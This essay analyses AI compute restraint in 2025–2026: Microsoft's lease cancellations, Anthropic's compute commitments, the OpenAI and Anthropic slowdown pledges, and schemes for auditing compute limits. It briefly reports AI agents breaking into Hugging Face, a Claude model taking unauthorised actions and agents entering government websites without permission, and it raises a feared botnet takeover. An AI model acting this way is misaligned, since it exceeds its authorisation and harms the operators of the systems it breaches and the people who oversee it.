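In February 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) described a report by the investment bank TD Cowen that Microsoft had cancelled data center leases. The bank's analysts put the cancelled leases at about 200 megawatts, according to Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say*. Microsoft had also let preliminary agreements expire and withdrawn from contracts for at least five plots of land.

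A month later the analysts' estimate was far higher. *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu and Lamba, 2025) reported that within six months Microsoft had abandoned projects in the United States and Europe that would have drawn 2 gigawatts. Microsoft added about that much capacity in the year to June 2025. Amodei has estimated that a gigawatt of AI computing costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so 2 gigawatts would cost $20 billion to $30 billion a year.

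Microsoft confirmed only part of this. In April 2025 it said it was "slowing or pausing" some early projects, including a $1 billion development in Ohio (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center*). It would keep two of the three Ohio sites as farmland. It had already paused the later phases of a large project in Wisconsin.

Microsoft said that building on such a scale required "agility and refinement", and that it would match investment to customer demand. TD Cowen gave two more specific reasons: Microsoft had more capacity than it needed under its new forecast, and it had decided not to support additional training by OpenAI. The two companies had changed their contract in January 2025 so that OpenAI could get computing power elsewhere. Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, saw nothing unusual. IT Brew (2025) quotes him as saying that a company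 spending $80 billion a year moves in and out of leases, many of which it had never formally signed.

None of these explanations describes restraint in the strict sense, because each implies that Microsoft no longer had a profitable use for the capacity. The company's capital spending, including leases it accounts for as purchases, also fell only slightly, and in only one quarter.

| Quarter ending | Microsoft's capital spending |
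|---|---|
| December 2024 | $22.6 billion |
| March 2025 | $21.4 billion |
| June 2025 | $24.2 billion |
| September 2025 | $34.9 billion |
| September 2026 | $45.2 billion |

TD Cowen found that Google was taking up the capacity from Microsoft's abandoned projects outside the United States, while Meta was taking up the capacity inside it. Microsoft's retreat therefore moved computing power to its competitors, and the industry may have built nearly as much as before.

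### A shortage within weeks

At the end of April 2025, three weeks after Microsoft confirmed the Ohio pause, its finance chief, Amy Hood, warned that demand for AI services would exceed its capacity after June. In July she expected the shortage to last until December, and in October until at least the middle of 2026. Dropping the projects cannot explain the shortage she first warned of, since most were at an early stage and would not have been running by then, but it may have made the later shortage worse.

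Microsoft had been giving up leases in March 2025, but by the autumn it was renting capacity from other companies because it could not build fast enough to catch up. In September it agreed to pay the data centre company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years, and in November it signed a five-year contract worth $9.7 billion with another, IREN.

Demand still exceeded supply a year later, Hood said in remarks reported by 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had risen 48% in a year. Even so, Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026 after forecasting more than $50 billion, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026). An outsider might have taken this for a second slowdown, but Hood said that some suppliers had delivered computing capacity late and that Microsoft expected to spend more than $50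 billion in the following quarter.

### How a good forecast can bankrupt a company

Anthropic had to order computing power a year or two before it knew how much customers would buy. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why the company was not buying far more. Amodei expected AI as able as "a country of geniuses" within a few years, which would seem to justify almost any purchase.

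Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but not about how soon it would bring in money. Anthropic's annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 billion in late 2026 and $1 trillion in late 2027. Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing power a year to match, but revenue would reach only $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late. Amodei said that after such an order, even $800 billion in revenue would not save the company from bankruptcy.

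Caution can be sensible even for an optimistic company. Suppose, to use smaller figures, that each dollar of computing power supports up to two dollars of sales and the company has no other costs. Customers will want $100 billion of its services next year, or only $10 billion if growth comes a year late.

| Computing power bought in advance | Profit if growth comes on time | Profit if growth comes a year late |
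|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | −$40 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 0 |

If the company sees a 60% chance that growth will come on time, the larger order earns $14 billion on average and the smaller one $6 billion. But a company with $20 billion in reserve would have a 40% chance of going bankrupt after the larger order. The smaller order is safe, but if growth comes on time, the company has to turn away four-fifths of its demand.

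Patel objected that a company with such capable AI could use spare computing power for research, and that buying less would hurt it if a competitor bought a trillion dollars' worth. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but thought a competitor buying that much might go bankrupt first. He also argued that each extra dollar of research spending achieves less than the last. He said that by calling Anthropic's purchases responsible, he had meant the care it took over them, not the absolute amount. Anthropic was spending only "somewhat less" than some others, and the largest orders Patel suggested were impossible because nobody could make that many chips.

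Anthropic was cautious because of a forecast, so it would become less cautious as the forecast improved. Amodei did not present this caution as a way to slow AI down.

### Anthropic's contracts after revenue took off

Revenue soon exceeded even the tenfold forecast. Growing steadily at tenfold a year from $10 billion would have brought annualised revenue to about $42 billion by mid-August 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, a rate of $67 billion a year.

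Anthropic ran short of computing power. In March 2026 it tightened the limits on subscribers' use of its Claude models at busy hours, and it relaxed them in May after renting a data centre from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company.

Inter Capital, an investment firm, describes three large contracts from that spring. Amazon would supply up to 5 gigawatts, and Google and Broadcom would supply about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips between 2027 and 2031. SpaceX would receive $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side could leave on 90 days' notice. By Amodei's estimate, the 8.5 gigawatts from the first two contracts would cost between $85 billion and $128 billion a year once fully running. That is more than Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

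Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the SpaceX deals had grown to as much as $120.5 billion by October. Anthropic was also arranging its own data centres, where it would lease the chips while partners found the sites and electricity.

Estimates of Anthropic's total purchase commitments differ, partly because some leave out leased chips. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute*, count at least $475 billion in cloud services and as much as $750 billion with the chip leases. Mowshowitz estimates roughly $800 billion. Some of the contracts last up to 20 years, so even the highest estimate works out to far less per year than the trillion dollars a year that Amodei had refused to order.

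Outside investors and lenders made purchases on this scale possible.

- In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors.
- In June a group including Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom sought about $35 billion in debt to supply it with more than a gigawatt. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) explains that a separate company would borrow the money, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic.
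- In November the company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its stock market listing, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Together with a private sale of shares, the listing raised $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

The risk that Amodei had described remained. Herrera and Kahn point out that Anthropic must pay for much of this computing power even if it doesn't use it, while many customers can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had firmly committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly 2% of what Anthropic owed for cloud services alone. The company still worried about overbuying, but its forecast now justified a much larger order.

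### Apple rents instead of building

Apple spent about $12.7 billion on property and equipment in the year to September 2025, including shops, offices and factory tools. At the start of 2025, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in its fiscal year, Alphabet $75 billion and Meta up to $65 billion, according to Babu and Lamba. Apple could have afforded similar spending, since it bought back about $90 billion of its own shares in the year to September.

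Some of the computing power behind Apple's AI appears in other companies' accounts, so counting only the chips Apple owns would understate how much it uses. Apple trained the server model it introduced in 2024 on 8,192 of Google's chips. In January 2026, the two companies announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models, reportedly for about $1 billion a year.

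Renting a finished model, unlike renting chips to train one, can reduce the industry's total demand for training. Apple's decision to rent Gemini probably did, since trying to match it would have required a second large training run. The decision also left Apple dependent on a competitor. But Apple got the use of a frontier model without giving up much, and its payments help Google pay for the next one, so the arrangement is mostly outsourcing rather than restraint. A limit on how many chips each company may own would hardly affect a company like Apple, and others could get around the limit by copying its arrangement.

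### Idle servers

A company can also leave computing power unused because it bought more than it needed. In December 2026 The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers knew of AI startups quietly trying to find other users for servers they had rented. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, a second-hand account of the report, explains that developers had signed long contracts when chips were scarce and kept paying when their training runs paused. One of the sellers was a well-known startup with sales of tens of millions of dollars a month, so it probably wasn't selling because of financial trouble.

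Anthropic also gave up some chips when it decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H200s, which SpaceX then offered to new tenants at about $5 an hour each, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. At that price, the whole cluster costs about $2.2 billion a year. SpaceX cut its prices on newer chips for smaller customers by 20% to 35%.

Anthropic more likely returned the 50,000 chips to replace them with newer ones than to slow down, since it had just signed for much more computing power. The old chips were not going out of use either, as SpaceX wanted another tenant for them by early 2027. But a rival could easily misread the return as part of a slowdown, because Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in the same month.

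A company can start using idle servers at once, unlike servers it never bought. A startup that rents 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 looks more restrained than a competitor using all 7,000 of its chips, but it could overtake that competitor the same day. If the startup sublets the other 4,000 for three months, its breakout time is at most three months.

Low sales can speed up research by freeing computing power. Amodei gave Patel the example of a company that buys $100 billion of computing power a year and plans to use half of it to serve customers. If customers need only $30 billion of it, the company has $70 billion left for research instead of $50 billion. A drop in sales could also leave Anthropic's researchers with more chips. According to Herrera and Kahn, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion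 to serve its customers.

### What competitors could conclude

Microsoft held back for about a year, from the first projects it abandoned in late 2024 until customer demand led it to rent large amounts of computing power in September 2025. Anthropic signed its big contracts within about three months of Amodei's interview, once its revenue had grown faster than expected. Apple has held back for longer than either because it has been able to rent what it needed. If Google stopped supplying it or raised the price steeply, Apple would have reason to build its own capacity.

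Competitors' spending did not end any of these episodes, and no company had made its purchases conditional on what others bought. Microsoft spent less than expected in early 2025 because it had changed its forecast, and again in September 2026 because suppliers were late. A rival watching the totals could not have told these causes apart or known what Microsoft would buy next. DeepSeek's founder had at least explained its policy of refusing outside money, although he too was free to change it.

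Such inferences are risky because cancelled data centres take a long time to replace. If a rival had cancelled its own data centres in March 2025 because Microsoft seemed to be stopping, it would have learned of its mistake within about six months, but replacing the cancelled capacity would have taken a year or two.

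## The slowdown pledges of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said that the leading AI companies should slow down. They said they were worried about the safety of their models, whereas Microsoft and Apple had held back on computing power for business reasons. By the end of November both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed some of their own work for weeks at a time, but both had also released new models.

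Anthropic and OpenAI had disagreed more in June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules.

### Pauses during the summer

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions that summer, during a test without its usual safeguards.

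OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Some of this work had restarted by the time of the announcement, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI launched Astra in early September.

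At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, while the pretraining researchers worked on safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, so the length of the pause depended on results rather than a fixed date.

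Both pauses followed real incidents, which makes the stated reasons plausible. But some online commenters quoted by Liu pointed out that outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a training run that has gone badly, and suspected that other companies would start using the same explanation. OpenAI's investors were already disappointed that its revenue had grown only 18% between the first and second quarters. That made a delay expensive, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to want a respectable explanation for one.

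### Amodei's three steps

On 11 September Bloomberg reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers. He added that some of them might not agree, according to Reuters' summary in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). This was at most an offer of a conditional commitment. OpenAI also had less to lose than usual from slowing down at the time. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had left the company short of computing power, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Chips taken off training could have served the customers it was turning away.

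The next day, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm of agents that had attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

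Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that the steps need not come strictly in this order.

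He said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not act on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's 2023 pause rule is compatible with this view, since it would have applied only once a model had crossed a danger threshold.

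Altman answered the same day in a message quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, and promised evaluators the same kind of access. The heads of several other companies also voiced support, and Hassabis of Google DeepMind had leaned towards a joint pause as early as January. None of this general support required a company to give anything up. The promise of evaluators was more specific, because outsiders could later see whether a company had let them in.

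Agreement on the second step proved harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed. The article expressed doubt that all the leading developers would agree on one.

### What OpenAI paused and what it released

In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, its second pause in two months. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company had just disclosed further cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including agents that entered government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety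 systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

By 19 November OpenAI had released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*), so its customers had waited less than eight weeks after the delay for a new top model. The condition for restarting training was OpenAI's own confidence, so nobody outside the company could tell when it had been met.

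Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Their post for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed that all leading developers accept limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

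They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that typically gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. OpenAI's chief scientist had already published the scores of the company's own models, so other companies at least have numbers to compare with theirs. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post set no first limit, named nobody to check compliance and proposed no penalty.

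Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. Never building it would be an enormous sacrifice, but the pledge, like the promise in OpenAI's charter to assist a rival, requires nothing until OpenAI itself decides that the condition applies. For now, they considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

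### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared a few hours before OpenAI's post. In it, he proposed five principles for American law and listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. Some news reports conflated these steps, although they affect different stages of a model's life cycle.

Two of the pledges concern models that Anthropic had already trained. It paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passages on both.

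Anthropic separately moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's paragraph on the delay. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

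According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), Anthropic planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. It was also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own code, to give thieves fewer ways in.

Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by making researchers rely on the older model a little longer. Anthropic could still use the new model for safety research. For a future law, Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

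| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Support in principle | Shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people | Laws to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the frontier |
| Promise with a date or a number | None reported for slowing development | No pretraining of the next model before January, and a 14-day wait after training each frontier model |
| Act already done | Two training pauses, in August and September, and a delayed release | A training pause in the summer, a pause in general releases and limits on internal use |

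The January date counts as a promise because Amodei announced it on 30 November, when perhaps most of the six weeks were still to come. The 14-day wait also remains a promise, at least until Anthropic next finishes a model that advances the frontier. Anthropic alone decides which models qualify, unless its evaluators can challenge the decision.

### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival carried on at full speed, the delay would use up half of Anthropic's lead. But six weeks is short compared with the one or two extra years he had hoped for in September, at about 12% of one year or 6% of two.

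Delaying one training run may also postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the delay. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated this effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, a six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated how long dangerous capabilities would be postponed.

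The 14-day wait had a larger effect in the model because it applies again to every new system. If Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period of fastest progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and would be able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These are medians of wide distributions, and they assume the legal wait begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

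Short delays add up when a company repeats them for every model. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model every 90 days. If it waits 14 days before using each of the year's four models for capabilities research, its researchers go without the newest model for 56 days a year. The company loses less than 56 days of progress because they can still use the previous model. With a 90-day wait, each model would become available for research only when its successor was finished, so researchers would always be one generation behind.

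If these estimates are roughly right, the temporary experiment matters more than the six-week delay that made the headlines. It is also easier to abandon unnoticed, because a researcher can start using a model on the thirteenth day instead of the fifteenth without any visible change, while a large training run that starts early occupies thousands of chips.

### No limit on money or chips

None of the commitments reported so far limits how much capital a company may raise or how many chips it may buy. Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in the last week of October, as Parekh noted, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The listing and an accompanying private sale raised $119.5 billion. Amodei published the second essay eleven days after trading began. By then Anthropic had signed the contracts for computing power, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the essay was not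 reported to have changed them.

Resource restraint can also mean leaving capacity unused, so Anthropic's delay might still qualify. Anthropic gave something up if it left the chips meant for pretraining idle from November to January, or used them only for safety work. But if it used them to improve or test other models, it mostly changed the order of its work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Nothing Anthropic is reported to have published rules this out.

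A company may buy more chips in good faith, because safety work needs them too. Liu reports that OpenAI estimates its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. A company with a fixed number of chips would therefore get about a sixth less of that work done. It could make up the difference by buying 20% more chips, but an outsider who saw only the order could not tell whether the company was speeding up or keeping its pace while monitoring its models more closely.

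According to Johnson, Amodei discussed two ways the law could slow AI. It could cap the computing power that companies use for research and development, or block the training and deployment of more capable models until their safeguards catch up. He was open to both but preferred the second, because it would give companies that want to resume a reason to invent better safeguards, which a cap on computing power would not.

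Lifland prefers the cap because he thinks people will always dispute whether a dangerous model's safeguards are good enough, given how weak the science of risk assessment still is. He supports letting the government block a model anyway, because he trusts companies' judgment even less. A cap on chip-hours would avoid much of that dispute, but it would do less to reward safety, and someone would have to distinguish research from other uses of the same chips. The companies' pledges follow Amodei's preference. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped particular runs and releases until they were satisfied with their safeguards, and neither accepted a cap on computing power.

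### An example for rivals, or an advantage for the leader

The best argument for Anthropic's delay is that the company made a sacrifice before any law or rival required it to. Amodei described a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on others to adopt them. He tells new hires to let the companies they turned down know which practice drew them to Anthropic. He wrote that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

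The embedded evaluators fit this account. Altman promised them within a day of Amodei's first essay, and by 19 November OpenAI had what Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded evaluators". But they are limited evidence, because OpenAI had already been discussing how to slow down and might have chosen evaluators anyway. Accepting evaluators is also a smaller sacrifice than postponing a model, and no company is known to have postponed pretraining in response to Anthropic's example. OpenAI's pause, which Deutscher calls "a similar step", began in September after the company lost control of an agent, two months before Anthropic's delay.

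Publicity makes the promise somewhat harder to break. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead, someone on its staff would probably expose it. Amodei would also lose trust if he ended the delay early after announcing it publicly. This is a form of tying one's hands, although Anthropic angered people by abandoning its pause rule and was still able to list its shares nine months later.

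The commenter Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether while others continue. Suppose the transition to very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company leads it, and 60% if a less careful one does. By stopping alone, the careful company would then double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none will stop.

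In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's basic strategy of competing to build the most powerful AI in order to set an example (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that this draws others into racing on capability as well as safety, and that the safety standard Anthropic sets is still far too low. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example from second place, though with less force. He believes the advantages of leading have outweighed the harm. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's record is mixed, because it has sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes has not.

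Rivals also have a reason to distrust a leader who asks for a slowdown, because if every company slows equally, the leader stays ahead. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5.2, which matched GPT-6.2 Astra on one index of capability and beat it by three points on another, according to Mowshowitz. A company loses least by postponing its next model when its current one is new and still among the best. But a lead that small is easy to lose, and Anthropic delayed its own work without waiting for others to agree, whereas a company that wanted only to keep its rank would have made its delay conditional on theirs.

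OpenAI's motives are just as hard to judge from outside. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared Altman's warning to a headline from a satirical newspaper, since few people are in a better position to slow AI down. Altman argues that a cautious company would fall behind without shared rules. His two training pauses show that OpenAI could stop alone for a few weeks, but both followed accidents, and carrying on after them would have embarrassed the company.

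It is too early to say whether any of these pledges will last. In early December 2026, Anthropic's delay was not yet due to end, and no one had reported a model to which the 14-day wait applied. Amodei still regarded stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Anthropic can drop the wait or start pretraining whenever it chooses, and it could resume almost immediately because the chips are already under contract.

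## How outsiders could check a limit on AI computing power

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when their safeguards were good enough to resume work, so their rivals had nothing to measure. A limit on compute would give rivals a figure to check. It could apply to the chips a company owns or rents, the compute used in a single training run, or the share of the company's compute used for capabilities R&D (research, experiments and training meant to make models more capable).

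| Limit on | What an outsider has to see | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned or rented | Every chip the company can use, whoever owns it | Move chips from serving customers to research |
| Compute in one training run | Every job that went into one model | Run more experiments or train more models |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities R&D | Every chip, and what each one is doing | Buy more chips, so that the same share pays for more research |

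Outsiders can estimate the number of chips without entering a building. To check a training run or the share of computing power used for research, they need records from inside the company or instruments attached to its machines.

### Counting chips from outside

A few manufacturers make nearly all advanced AI chips, so their delivery records would be the best starting point for a count. Their published accounts are less useful, because an American listed company must disclose when one customer brings in at least 10% of its revenue but doesn't have to name that customer. Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres, and the chips they keep don't appear in their sales figures.

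Buyers' financial accounts show how much they spend, but it is hard to work out how many chips that spending covers. Estimates of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, and the price per chip is also uncertain. For example, the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX would rent about 340,000 chips around the clock at $5 an hour each, or 570,000 at $3. A private company such as DeepSeek may not publish accounts.

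Electricity use is harder to disguise. Sastry and colleagues' example cluster of 20,000 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, so a million similar chips would need at least 1.25 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A company has to arrange a supply of that size with a utility long in advance, and local authorities often publish planning applications and permits for backup generators. Satellite images show the substation and cooling equipment being installed. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so outsiders can roughly estimate the site's maximum power use from the amount of cooling equipment.

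Power is only an indirect measure of compute. If a company switches to chips that do twice as much work per watt, its compute doubles for the same power draw, and the site looks the same from above. Small sites are also easy to overlook. A cluster of 50,000 chips would draw a little over 60 megawatts at the same power per chip, which is not unusual for an ordinary data centre.

Inspectors on site could count chips much more accurately without looking at every one. If they picked 300 at random from the company's list and all the serial numbers matched the manufacturer's records, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries were false. The sample wouldn't include chips in a hall that the company had left off the list, so inspectors would still need the satellite images and power records.

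Chips could also report where they are. The software generally times how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require location checks from companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, though it has given no start date. Nvidia's tracking tool covers 100,000 chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not to distinguish two data centres on the same industrial estate.

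None of these methods identifies who is using a rented chip. When Anthropic decided to give up about 50,000 of SpaceX's older chips, a satellite image of the data centre would not have shown who rented them next. An AI company under a limit could therefore rent chips that it was no longer allowed to buy. One remedy is to require chip owners to report who rents from them and AI companies to report whom they rent from, and then to compare the two lists. This works only if the chip owners are subject to the same rule, and a small cloud company abroad might not be.

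### Adding up one training run

A limit on a single training run can be stated simply as a number of arithmetic operations, such as 10²⁶. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day and reach the limit in about 29 days.

An outsider who knew that the company had 100,000 such chips and had kept them running for 29 days still couldn't tell whether it had trained one model up to the limit or ten much smaller ones. The outsider would also have to know which jobs belonged to which model.

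The company and its checkers also need to agree on which computing counts towards the limit. Say a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, another 3 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write training examples, and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The model is 20% under a limit of 10²⁶ operations if only pretraining counts, but 30% over if all three uses do. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such ambiguities create loopholes in laws that depend on compute thresholds. They propose seven accounting principles meant to reduce gaming without discouraging companies from using compute for safety. If every safety test counted towards the limit, for instance, a company close to it would have a reason to test less.

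### An audit of how the chips are used

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed plan for checking what share of its compute a company uses for research. Each company would regularly publish how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. Dean and Larsen released the plan quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

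The company would first log every job its chips run, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the log would also include the person responsible, the code and the datasets. For a model answering questions, it would include which model was used, how much text it processed and whether its answers would later be used for training. The log would link each job to any jobs it launched, so an auditor could trace an experiment back to the AI agent that started it. For customers whose conversations the company has agreed not to keep, the log would record how much compute they used but not what they used it for.

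The company would then convert its different chips into one unit, such as H100 equivalents. Suppose it has 400,000 H100s and 240,000 newer chips, and counts each newer chip as 2.5 H100s, for a total of one million. If it uses 60,000 of the newer chips for capabilities research, they count as 150,000 H100s, or 15% of the total. But if a newer chip is worth 3.5 H100s for this kind of work, the share is nearly 17%. Whether the company meets its limit could therefore depend on the conversion ratio, and Dean and Larsen want the ratios published.

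The hardest step is classification, in which AI models and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This includes training a better model, preparing data for it, and running coding agents that help with the research. They concede that the category is hard to define precisely.

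Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similar approach. They would count all of an AI company's work as capabilities work except narrow safety work and narrow product development. A rule with no exemptions would be simplest and leave nothing to argue about, but exempting safety work lets companies put spare compute into it. They would count doubtful jobs as capabilities work, because wrongly exempting research does more damage than wrongly counting something harmless. Jobs that use very little compute can go in either category.

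The next step is to estimate how many chips are idle, meaning spares, machines under repair and new racks that nobody has switched on. In Dean and Larsen's example, these make up 7% of the total. Under a 15% cap, that would be equal to nearly half of what the company may use for capabilities research, so an auditor would want evidence that those chips were really idle.

The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and any discrepancy the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classified as harmless, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of that compute was really capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only 1% was, a single sample would probably miss it, but a year of samples taken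 every two weeks would almost certainly include at least one. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities research. Dean and Larsen also want false disclosures to carry legal penalties.

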